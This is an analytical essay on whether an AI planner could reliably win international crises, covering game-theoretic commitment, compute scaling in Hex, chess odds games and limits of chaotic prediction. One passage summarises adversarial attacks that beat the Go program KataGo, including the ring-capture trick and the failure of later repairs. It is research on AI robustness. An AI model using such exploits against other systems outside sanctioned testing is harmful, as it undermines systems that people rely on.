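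No real planner is omniscient, so Brenn's ability to exploit Arvel's prediction depends on how accurate it is. Say Arvel predicts correctly with probability *p* and acts on its prediction. If the ranks are treated as scores, Brenn gets 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average by driving on and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) by swerving, so driving on is better when *p* exceeds ½. But a crash may be far worse than a score of 1. If it scores −100, driving on is better only when *p* is above about 98%. The paradox is therefore a weak threat to a moderately good planner in a nuclear crisis and a much stronger one in a trade dispute, where a collision does less damage.

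Brenn also has a way to win that doesn't depend on Arvel's planner. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up options. In Chicken, if Arvel waits, Brenn has time to tear off its steering wheel in full view of Arvel. Arvel then knows exactly what Brenn will do, which was the purpose of waiting, but its best response is to swerve.

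A commitment works only if the other side learns of it in time. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks. Soviet leaders plan to announce it a few days later, but an American general orders an attack before they do.

Brams thinks an omniscient player can sometimes escape the paradox if the rules let the players keep moving after their first choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that there is no escape in normal games, where the players simply choose their strategies. A crisis does continue after the first choice, so Arvel has some hope of outlasting Brenn's commitment, but only if Brenn can later undo it.

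### When being a known predictor helps

In other games, being able to predict the opponent helps. Of the 78 games, Brams and Kilgour look at the 57 with no outcome that both players like best. In eight of these, a player who predicts accurately enough can bring about an outcome that both players rank first or second, but that neither would otherwise have reason to stick to. The paradox of omniscience doesn't arise in any of the eight.

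Brams and Kilgour read the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as one of the eight. The Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles or keep them in Cuba, and the United States could blockade the island or bomb the missile sites. They assume that the Americans would prefer to bomb if the missiles stayed and to blockade if they were withdrawn. By withdrawing the missiles, the Soviets get 3 if the Americans predict it and 2 if they don't. By keeping them, the Soviets get 1 if the Americans predict it and 4 if they don't. If the Americans predict correctly with probability *p*, withdrawing the missiles gives the Soviets an average of 2 + *p* and keeping them gives 4 − 3*p*, so the Soviets should withdraw when *p* is above ½.

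This version of the Cuban crisis differs from Chicken in the best reply to a stubborn opponent. Here, the best American reply to defiance is an air strike, which the Soviets would hate. In Chicken, Arvel's best reply is to get out of the way, which is what Brenn wants. Waiting for the opponent to commit helps when the best reply hurts the opponent, but backfires when the best reply is to give in.

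Experts disagree about whether the real crisis was of the helpful kind. Brams and Kilgour infer the rankings mainly from what President Kennedy and his brother said and wrote, while several other analysts have treated the crisis as Chicken. If experts still can't agree sixty years later, with the letters published, Arvel's planner could easily get it wrong during the crisis itself.

Markets show the same split. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and a firm that makes *x* while its rival makes *y* earns *x*(1 − *x* − *y*). The 1 is the profit on the first unit sold, and the price falls as total output rises. If they choose at the same time, each makes 1/3 and earns 1/9. Now suppose one firm builds its factory first, where the other can see it, an arrangement called a Stackelberg duopoly. The follower's best reply to *x* is to make (1 − *x*)/2. Knowing this, the leader makes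 ½, and the follower makes ¼. The leader earns 1/8 and the follower earns 1/16, about 44% less than it would have earned if both had chosen at the same time. No planner can improve on the follower's reply, because ¼ is already the most profitable output when the leader makes ½.

If the firms choose prices instead, waiting can help. Suppose each firm's sales are 1, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price, and production costs nothing. When both firms set prices at the same time, each charges 2/3 and earns about 0.444. When one posts its price first, it charges 5/7 and earns 0.446, and the other undercuts it slightly and earns 0.460. Both earn more than when they set prices at the same time, but the second mover gains more. Arvel would need to know which sort of market, or crisis, it is in before deciding to wait.

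### When the look is blurred or costs something

So far, the second mover has seen the first move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. In the duopoly, suppose the follower is certain that the leader will make ½, then gets a report that the leader has made less. The follower will assume the report is wrong and make ¼ anyway. But the leader does better to make 3/8 if the follower will make ¼ regardless, so the follower was wrong to be certain of ½. The only output the follower can correctly be certain of is 1/3, and both firms then make 1/3, as they would if they moved at the same time.

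That would help Arvel, since Brenn's steering-wheel trick would fail whenever Arvel's view of it was a little unclear. But Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. If the players may randomise, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the ordinary leader-follower result when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game, each with a different signal quality, and finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players, so a commitment probably still works on real people when they see it slightly unclearly.

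A small cost of observing the leader has a similar effect. According to *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013), if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were hidden. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to observe it, and the leader gains nothing from committing if the follower isn't observing.

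In the duopoly, being known not to look at the leader's commitment raises the follower's profit from 1/16 to 1/9. Similarly, a government known not to look at its rival's commitments can be harder to coerce than one that watches them closely by satellite. Arvel might even do better by publicly switching off its planner, but Brenn would have to believe that it was off, and Arvel could easily switch it back on in secret.

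### Using the planner to move first

If moving first is often better, Arvel could use its planner to choose a commitment of its own, which need not be to a single move. Suppose that each week Brenn decides whether to send a shipment and Arvel decides whether to patrol. The scores below are again made up.

| | Brenn sends | Brenn sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Arvel patrols** | Arvel −5, Brenn −4 | Arvel −1, Brenn 0 |
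| **Arvel stays in port** | Arvel −9, Brenn +1 | Arvel 0, Brenn 0 |

Arvel still loses 5 when it catches a shipment, because of the clash that follows. If both sides choose in secret, then in the only equilibrium Arvel patrols 20% of the time, Brenn sends shipments 20% of the time, and Arvel averages −1.8. If Arvel instead publicly binds itself to patrol 21% of the time, on days chosen by lottery, Brenn would lose slightly on the average shipment. Brenn therefore stops sending them, and Arvel's average rises to −0.21. Without the binding promise, Arvel would be tempted to stop patrolling once the shipments stopped, because patrols reduce its payoff, and Brenn would start sending shipments again.

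Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In Chicken, for example, Arvel could commit to driving on. The result doesn't guarantee anything for a player who waits.

Kroer and Sandholm's work on short-sighted opponents, the closest match to Arvel's situation, also has the far-sighted player commit first. That player chooses a strategy for the whole game that exploits an opponent who searches only to a fixed depth. Finding the best such strategy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. It becomes easy if the opponent sees the whole position, looks only one move ahead, and doesn't break ties in the far-sighted player's favour.

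In Kroer and Sandholm's experiments on two recreational games, the short-sighted player often obtained the full value of the game if she had accurate scores for the positions she could see. So if Brenn's staff judge positions well, Arvel may gain little from seeing further. Kroer and Sandholm also warn that a player who tries to exploit a short-sighted opponent, but is wrong about how that opponent scores positions, can be exploited instead. Arvel therefore also needs to know how the staff score the positions they see.

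### Watching the preparations

Most real moves take preparation, which the other side can partly see. Kuhle's model covers this middle ground between a hidden move and a visible one. Two sides play matching pennies, and each round has three stages. First, each side prepares one of two actions. Each then receives a report on what the other is preparing. Arvel's reports are correct with probability *p* and Brenn's with probability *q*, both above ½. Finally, each side decides whether to go ahead. A battle takes place only if both accept it; otherwise, both start again with new preparations.

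In this baseline version, each side accepts only if its report promises victory. They can't both win, so in every battle one of the two reports is wrong. Arvel's chance of winning is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

If both sides' reports are right two-thirds of the time, this comes to ½. The enemy's willingness to fight is a bad sign, because it means the enemy also has a promising report. A naive commander overlooks this and expects to win two battles in three, because two reports in three are right. If Arvel's accuracy rises to ¾ while Brenn's stays at 2/3, Arvel wins 3/5 of the battles.

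Kuhle then gives one side the initiative, so it can force a battle whenever it likes. If Arvel has it, Brenn can no longer back out when its report is discouraging, so Arvel wins whenever Arvel's report is right. The next table keeps both accuracies at 2/3, and its last two rows apply Kuhle's formulas to that case.

| Version of the game | Arvel wins |
|---|---|
| Both sides must accept the battle | 1/2 |
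| Arvel can force a battle | 2/3 |
| Arvel can force a battle and also avoid one that Brenn wants | 4/5 |
| Arvel can force a battle, but Brenn's decoys replace a quarter of Arvel's reports | 1/2 |

Waiting helps in this model because the side with the initiative holds off until it has a good report. A planner that read the enemy's preparations more accurately would win more often. But the win rates come from good intelligence and mobile forces, and lookahead does not affect them.

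Decoys, such as inflatable tanks, are a cheap defence. When Arvel has the initiative and Brenn uses no decoys, Arvel's win rate equals the accuracy of its reports. If Brenn can replace a quarter of those reports with false ones, an accuracy of 2/3 falls to ½, which is no better than tossing a coin. If Arvel does not suspect decoys, it can do even worse, losing two battles in three when Brenn replaces half its reports.

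The model also puts no penalty on waiting, since either side can start again as often as it likes. Suppose instead that Arvel's payoff is +1 for a victory and −1 for a defeat, minus *c* for each extra round. With the initiative and reports that are right two-thirds of the time, Arvel should wait for a good report only if *c* is less than 1/3. A blockade that ruins trade, or an army that has to stay mobilised, could easily reduce the payoff by more than that.

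Waiting can also make it too late to respond, even if the opponent's commitment is then perfectly visible. In October 1962 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the missiles in Cuba would be ready in about ten days. Kennedy's advisers met in secret for six days, "trying to follow each of these roads to their ultimate conclusion", as one of them put it. Brams and Kilgour describe a similar deadline in Israel's dispute with Iran. The Israeli defence minister spoke of a "zone of immunity", the point after which Iran's nuclear facilities would be too well protected to attack.

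### The check

Whether Arvel should wait for a particular move depends on four questions. Can Arvel see the move, with little risk of decoys? Will Brenn be unable to change the move once Arvel has answered? Is there still time to answer, and would the gain from answering outweigh the losses? Does Brenn know that Arvel is predicting the move?

A contest passes if the answers to the first three questions are yes and Brenn either doesn't know about the planner or can't benefit from knowing. Strictly zero-sum contests meet the last condition, because Brenn cannot gain by letting Arvel see its move. Intercepting a convoy at sea or outbidding a rival who has already published an offer might pass. Outside zero-sum games, Arvel also has to work out its best answer to Brenn's firmest move. If that answer would hurt Brenn, the contest can still pass even when Brenn knows that Arvel can see the move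 coming.

The premise fails if Brenn can hide or fake its preparations, if the damage is done before Arvel can respond, or if Arvel's best response is to back down. A crisis in which both governments fear war more than they want the strait looks a lot like Chicken, and if Arvel waits, Brenn gets the first chance to commit. A good planner could notice this and recommend moving first, so it would still be useful, but waiting cannot be a general strategy for winning.

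Giving up options in a crisis doesn't necessarily make an opponent weaker, because the lost option may have been the option to retreat. Assuming that it does is a common mistake. The assumption is often true in chess, where players want to keep their options open.

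## Checking how much a planning lead is worth

Suppose Arvel's planner cannot plan all the way to the end of the crisis but chooses moves better than Brenn's staff do. Under the third premise, this is enough to win reliably. Arvel has to win one contest after another, which requires a very high chance of winning each one. A player who wins nine contests in ten has only a 35% chance of winning ten in a row.

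### What more computing power buys

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which turn a gap in points into an expected score. If Arvel's rating is *D* points above Brenn's, Arvel should average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an unusually clean measurement of how much computing power adds to a rating. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. A bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. He saved copies at different stages and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair. Another program,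 which plays these small boards perfectly, set the top of the rating scale.

Once a model had begun to improve on random play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones gives the rule of thumb that a player needs twice the opponent's compute to win two games in three. Putting 500 points per tenfold into the Elo formula gives slightly more than that:

| Arvel's lead in compute | Elo lead | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning ten in a row |
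|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 150 | 70% | 3% |
| 10 times | 500 | 95% | 58% |
| 100 times | 1,000 | 99.7% | 97% |

If crises worked like Hex, a state with twice its rival's computing power would be favoured to win each crisis but would almost certainly lose at least one of the first ten. Winning every contest would take something closer to a hundredfold lead.

The gains stop at perfect play. Jones's program learned to play perfectly on the 9×9 board in just under three hours on a single graphics card. Two perfect players who take turns going first score the same, even if one used a hundred times as much compute. So a planning lead gives no advantage in a contest simple enough for both sides to master.

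Harder games leave more room for improvement. Each extra row on the Hex board added about 500 points to the distance between random and perfect play, and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If compute kept growing at that rate up to a 19×19 board, far beyond the sizes Jones tested, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much compute as on the 9×9 board. Play in a real crisis is presumably far from perfect too, so Brenn shouldn't expect the limit set by perfect play to protect it.

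But nobody has measured the slope for crises, and even in board games strength doesn't always rise steadily. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero models of increasing size on four games. In Connect Four and Pentago, bigger models were stronger. In checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, strength rose with size and then fell. The models had not reached perfect play, since Oware models with different training settings were stronger. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause is the structure of these two games, in which many lines of play lead to the same few endings. Those endings turn up very often in training, and the largest models got better at them but worse at the early positions that matter more.

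### Thinking beforehand and thinking on the spot

A program like AlphaZero uses compute for training before the game and for search during it. Jones found that more of one can make up for less of the other. On the 9×9 board, a model with ten times the training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. This held until the search was down to a single position. His models normally searched 64 positions before each move. At this rate, a model with ten times the training could match them by searching about four positions, and a model with 34 times the training could do so by searching one.

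Arvel could therefore do most of its planning in peacetime. A planner with enough training could answer Brenn's moves at once with almost no lookahead, which is odd because the claimed advantage relies on seeing far ahead. Brenn could also benefit from the trade-off between training and search. If it obtained a planner with a tenth of the training, it could make up the difference by searching about 15 times as much during the crisis, and it has two weeks between its moves to do so.

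Jones was surprised that search did not take much less compute than training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare for all of them. That preparation helps only if the contest is the one the planner trained for, as it always is in Hex. If Arvel's simulator left out Brenn's option of publishing the secret terms, years of training would not have prepared the planner for that move, and it would have to work out a reply on the spot.

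Thinking for longer on the spot has limits too, at least for AI agents based on language models. Jones noticed that his two-thirds figure matches a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove a general version. If one player makes *n* independent attempts at a task and the other makes *m*, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). A player with ten times as many attempts therefore wins 10/11 of the time, a lead of 400 Elo points. An agent that learns from its earlier attempts should do better than this, and if it doesn't, it would do at least as well by starting afresh each time.

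Liu and colleagues tested four agents, including Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5, on 14 open-ended problems such as speeding up code for graphics processors. Each agent could use 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) per session. The researchers compared the best solutions found at different stages and counted the higher score as a win. All the agents kept improving. Several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but in the pooled results for all the problems, every agent was below that rate at the largest budgets.

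On one packing problem, splitting the 100 million tokens among three separate sessions beat ten short sessions by 355 points and a single long session by 264 points. The 264-point lead means about an 82% chance of finding the better solution. On tasks from a programming contest, the agents levelled off within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and eventually overtook them.

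These tasks have no opponent who responds, and newer models may keep improving for longer. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a planner that spends six months thinking about one crisis will keep increasing its lead over its human opponents.

### Seeing further than the opponent

Compute is an indirect measure of foresight. Kroer and Sandholm varied lookahead itself, in two tiny poker games. Kuhn poker has a three-card deck, one card per player, a single round of betting and a game tree of 55 positions. The other game, KJ, has a deck of two kings and two jacks, two rounds of betting and 199 positions. One player knows the whole tree, while the other looks only one or two moves ahead and relies on scores for the positions she sees there. When two moves look equally good to the short-sighted player, Kroer and Sandholm assume she picks the one worse for her opponent.

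The short-sighted player often gets the full value of the game if her scores are accurate. In Kuhn poker, she was given exact scores, which equal what each position would be worth if both sides played well. She got the full value when she looked two moves ahead, but her opponent could still exploit her when she looked only one move ahead. Kroer and Sandholm prove with a counterexample that exact scores are not always enough. One likely reason is that good play under hidden information mixes moves that are worth the same. She can learn from the scores that betting and checking are equally good, but not how often to do each. The same problem arose when Arvel always patrolled the north.

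Kroer and Sandholm then added random errors to the scores, averaging over at least 1,000 runs for each setting. In Kuhn poker, the larger the errors were, the more the far-sighted player won. In the KJ experiment with independent errors, looking two moves ahead instead of one helped a lot when the errors were small but little when they were large. So if Brenn wants to catch up, teaching its staff to judge positions better may help more than teaching them to look further ahead.

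Exploiting a short-sighted player also takes a lot of computing. The method finished most of the KJ cases in less than two seconds, but it was still running after two hours on a third poker game, which has 1,935 positions. The Arvel–Brenn crisis has 10^26 lines of play.

Whether seeing further helps at all can depend on whether the contest ends. Espinosa-Avila and Hernández-Quiroz (2013), in *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game*, argue that it helps in dominoes because the players run out of tiles and the one who sees further sees the end first. They contrast this with a model by the economist Philippe Jehiel, in which two players take turns in a game that repeats with the same options every time. They report that longer foresight brings no improvement in that model. A single crisis over a strait is more like dominoes, whereas a long rivalry in which the same disputes recur may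 be closer to Jehiel's game.

### How little a weak player needs

Two theorems suggest that a weak player can hold off a much stronger one. Both are about zero-sum games, in which Brenn can protect itself by randomising, and about how simple that randomising can be.

In 1993 the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath studied two players who repeat the same zero-sum game forever and care about their average score. Each must play through a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's current state determines its move, and its next state depends on the opponent's move. Each player picks a machine before play begins, and may pick it at random. Ben-Porath proved that having the bigger machine gains a player almost nothing in the long run unless it is exponentially bigger. As the smaller machine grows, the average score of the player using it approaches the ordinary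 value of the game, provided that the number of states in the larger machine grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number in the smaller one. If the larger machine is bigger by a sufficiently large exponential factor, the player using it can do about as well as if they knew every opposing move in advance.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose Brenn tosses a coin 1,000 times in secret and builds a machine with 1,000 states that plays the results in a loop. Arvel's machine has a million states and starts each loop in one of them. By a standard bound on coin tosses, it has at most a 2-in-a-billion chance of guessing 60% or more of the tosses correctly from any particular starting state. The chance that at least one of the million states does that well is therefore at most 0.2%. So there is at least a 99.8% chance that Arvel's machine, though a thousand times larger, never wins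 60% of the rounds in any loop, however long the game lasts.

This protects Brenn much less than it seems to. A million states amount to only 20 bits of memory. Arvel needs 1,000 bits to record the whole loop. That is 2^1,000 states in Ben-Porath's terms, but it would fit on a sheet of paper. With that record, Arvel could win every round after the first loop. Any modern computer has exponentially more states than Brenn's machine. Brenn would be much safer tossing a new coin every round, which takes no memory.

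The second theorem, published by the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Neal Young in 1994, covers games with a great many possible plans. Each player chooses a plan in secret, the game is zero-sum, and scores run from 0 to 1. If Arvel has *N* plans, there is a list of about ln *N* / (2ε²) plans for Brenn such that picking one at random, with equal chances, gets Brenn within ε of the value of the game. If Brenn accepts scoring up to 0.1 below that value, about 700 plans are enough when Arvel has a million, and about 1,400 are enough when Arvel has a trillion.

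So a huge number of options on Arvel's side doesn't force Brenn to prepare for each one. But the theorem proves only that the short list exists. The proof draws the plans at random from a perfect strategy, so Brenn would need to have already solved the game or find the list another way. The list also stops being short in a long crisis, because a full plan must specify what Arvel would do after every possible series of replies. If both sides saw each other's moves in the 26-week crisis, Arvel's possible plans would number 1 followed by about a trillion zeros, and the formula would give Brenn a list of about 10^14 plans. Secrecy would reduce the number of plans available to Arvel, because it can't react to moves it doesn't see.

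Neither theorem helps Brenn if the value of the game is bad for it. For example, a country with one patrol boat may play perfectly and still lose the strait.

### Starting with fewer pieces

In the claim, Arvel and Brenn have equal arms. Chess shows what happens when arms are unequal, because the stronger player can start without some pieces, a handicap known as "odds".

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes playing Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, on these terms. titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, against about 3550 for Stockfish, which works out at roughly a one-in-a-million chance of winning a normal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without its bishops, they split four games. Without one rook, Stockfish won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed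 a draw, and titotal needed around 30 more for a first win.

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a rook five, titotal started the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30. After all the knights and bishops had gone, it was 27 against 18, a bigger advantage in proportion, on a board with fewer pieces left to set traps. titotal concludes that for any level of intelligence there is some imbalance in resources that it cannot overcome.

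That is probably right, but the experiment understates the necessary imbalance. An ordinary chess program chooses moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. In a lost position, this gives it little basis for choosing a move that a human would find hard to answer, just as backward induction kept Arvel from gambling on a nervous Brenn. Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned by playing against itself, now has versions built for odds games. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they were trained using a model of how people play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds games, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to create chances.

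These versions do far better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match on 29 November 2025. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. In 31 games without one of its rooks, the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2166, about a thousand points above titotal's. The program played at blitz speed, running up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Every human who won had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some who lost scored 90 to 92%.

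Leela could give bigger odds to people with less time. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports a contest in which the program gave up its queen for a knight. The contest offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes a game plus one second a move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Larry Kaufman) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost a match at rook odds by 9½ to 4½. He had already lost 14–2 at knight odds.

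Kaufman, a grandmaster, helps run these programs and wrote the reports on the two events, so the reports are not independent evidence. Many of the players in Jerusalem were also young and probably underrated. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* gives two likely reasons why the program's results in casual online games overstate its strength. People stop playing once they win consistently, and they copy the program's quick pace when they could take more time.

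Even so, these results are the best evidence for the third premise. A program can beat strong, careful humans even when it starts with less. It doesn't need an unbeatable line of play, because it can keep the position complicated until they make mistakes.

How well that works in a crisis depends partly on how many chances there are to make a decisive mistake. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the version that gave up its queen for a knight. If Brenn's staff had a 3% chance of a decisive mistake on each move, they would make at least one in 88% of 70-move games, but in only 33% of 13-move crises.

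Time also helps the weaker side. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the rook-odds program plays at about a 2900 level against top grandmasters in blitz and about a 2300 level against the Jerusalem players at the slower pace. Programs also gain from extra time, but this one always played fast. Brenn's staff have two weeks between moves, far longer than any chess player, but they also have more to think about.

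A material advantage is worth more to a skilled player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps only 50 to an average eight-year-old, because weak players soon lose a piece anyway. If Brenn has the larger fleet but uses it badly, Arvel may need only a modest planner to cancel the advantage.

### Draws and luck

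A draw can be as good as a win for a side that only wants to keep what it has. The human players found it fairly easy to draw with the program that gave up its queen for a knight, because it would usually let them repeat moves while it was still far behind, but draws didn't count towards the prize. If Brenn already holds the strait, a stalemate leaves it in control, so Arvel needs an outright win. Arvel may have to take risks that a planner that only needed a draw would avoid.

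Luck also limits what skill can achieve. Suppose luck, such as a storm, a leak or a sudden change of government, settles 30% of crises and is equally likely to favour either side. Even if Arvel wins 99.7% of the others, the win rate that a hundredfold lead gives in Hex, it wins only about 85% overall. Its chance of winning ten crises in a row is 19%, compared with 97% if luck played no part. Even a perfect planner could not raise its overall win rate above 85%.

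### Opponents who look for a weakness

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Jones mentions this assumption as their main limitation, since it fails in games such as rock-paper-scissors. It also failed in Go, where a program far stronger than any human lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a leading Go program trained by methods like AlphaZero's. They trained a second program solely to beat it. During training, this attacker could consult KataGo's own network to predict its moves. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it was bad at normal Go.

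The attacker's main method is to build a small group of stones that is safe from capture, lure KataGo into surrounding that group with a ring of stones, and then surround the ring. KataGo misjudges the ring as safe and doesn't defend it until it is too late to stop the attacker from capturing all of it. Giving KataGo more search made the attack less successful but did not stop it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

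The repairs have not held up well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three of them. One trained KataGo on positions people constructed to show the trick. Another alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to beat them, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Some of the repaired programs could withstand the original attack, but all three lost to new attackers trained against them, mostly through variations on the same ring trick.

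For Arvel, this means a planner could do brilliantly in every test against human staffs and still have a weakness that an amateur could exploit. Measuring its average strength would do little to reveal this weakness, and more lookahead may not remove it if it comes from how the planner judges positions.

It is less clear that Brenn could find the weakness. Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo and could make their attacker practise against it repeatedly. Brenn would normally have no copy of Arvel's planner and only one crisis in which to test it. Pim Niemeijer, the Stratego champion, had three weeks to look for a flaw in Ataraxos and won only one game of 20. Arvel's advantage therefore depends on keeping the planner secret. If Arvel builds it on a model that anyone can download, or if Brenn's spies steal it, Brenn can practise against it in advance and teach what it learns to an ordinary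 staff officer.

### The check

The first step is to measure the lead in wins. Computing power or moves of lookahead can stand in for wins only where somebody has measured how they translate into wins, as Jones did for Hex. The trials should use people with as much time and motivation as they would have in a real crisis. The next step is to identify what protects the weaker side, such as a large element of luck or a result that Brenn would accept as a draw. The last is to check how unequal the starting resources are, and whether the planner has overcome a similar handicap before.

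A contest passes the strong test if the planner wins nearly all of a long series against the best available opponents, starting from equal or slightly worse positions. Some of those opponents must have had a copy of the planner to practise against. Ordinary chess against unaided humans comes close to passing. Chess at rook odds passes a weaker test, in which the planner is the favourite but regularly loses or draws.

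The premise fails if Brenn can hold out for a draw, if luck decides a large share of contests, if Arvel starts too far behind, or if Brenn can find and exploit a weakness in the planner. Playing strength varies with the conditions of play. The rook-odds program's rating, for example, differs by about 600 points between fast and slow chess, yet people often mistakenly treat a planner's strength as a single number that applies everywhere.

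The board-game evidence makes it plausible that a good planner would win more often than it lost in crises between two equally armed states. It doesn't support a win rate like 99.7%, which Arvel would need for a long run of victories, because nobody has played through enough comparable crises to measure the rate.

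## Checking how far ahead events can be predicted

Backward induction gives Arvel a reply to every move in the tree, so Arvel doesn't have to guess what Brenn will do next. But Arvel does have to know what each move leads to. In the week-25 table, a blockade that meets escorts always leaves Arvel on −2, but in a real strait two ships might collide, which would change the score. The fourth premise is that Arvel can foresee such consequences far enough ahead.

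A planner can handle some uncertainty by adding chance events to the tree. If escorts lead to a collision one time in ten, and a collision leaves Arvel on −20, the blockade is worth −3.8 on average instead of −2. This works only if the odds are about right, and odds are harder to estimate for events further ahead. The prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple base rate, such as how often past crises of the same kind ended in war.

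### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results. Any error in the forecaster's picture of the start keeps multiplying, by roughly the same factor in each unit of time. A forecast therefore stays usable for about

*T* = *τ* × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

where *τ*, the Lyapunov time, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same fixed amount of time, however good the measurements already are.

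Heninger (2023) works through an example from pinball. Three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, stand at the corners of a triangle with gaps of 5 cm between them. There is no friction, and the player wants the ball to bounce among the disks for as long as possible. Suppose the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of where the player aimed. Because the disk is curved, this error changes the angle at which the ball meets the surface by at least the error divided by the radius. The bounce doubles that change, and the ball then travels at least 5 cm to the next disk, so the error there is at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times as large.

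Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball heading for the centre of a disk could miss it. Aiming more carefully wouldn't help much, because at that scale, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

The next table applies the same growth rate to three levels of precision and counts the bounces until the error reaches 2 cm.

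| Initial error | Bounces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, which extends the prediction by about four bounces. Forecasting a crisis could require similar increases in precision. If the error in Arvel's picture doubled every week, a forecast covering all 26 weeks would need an initial error 67 million times smaller than the largest error Arvel could tolerate. However, nobody has measured how fast errors grow in crises or shown that they grow at a single rate.

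Even these small returns may be an overestimate. In the well-known model of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, a forecaster can see as far ahead as they like if the initial error is small enough. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes a later paper in which he proposed that, in some fluids with both large and small swirls, no improvement in measurement can extend a forecast beyond a finite limit. Small swirls change faster than large ones, so each finer level of detail goes out of date sooner. If the first improvement adds four days, the second two, the third one and so on, the total never exceeds eight days. A conflict also has fast and slow parts, since a ship's captain can change the situation in minutes while an alliance takes years to form, but whether Lorenz's result applies to conflicts is unknown.

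### What no intelligence could foresee

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature, and so could know the future as well as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no AI could do this, even with unlimited computing power and memory, because it would have to measure the world with finite precision and chaos would amplify the measurement errors.

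Heninger and Johnson point out that a machine can fail to outdo people either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well, such as long-range forecasting of a chaotic system. Weather simulations, for example, do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Short-range weather forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and they guess that this took exponentially growing computing power, which is what the formula implies.

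Some things remain predictable in a chaotic system. Nobody can say whether a storm will hit the strait on a given day three months from now, but old records give the odds, and Arvel can build the tree from odds alone. Heninger and Johnson warn that even this can fail, because the odds may change unpredictably or the system may settle into one of several patterns depending on how it started. Crises seem prone to this. If a coup replaces Brenn's cautious government with a reckless one, the old odds no longer apply.

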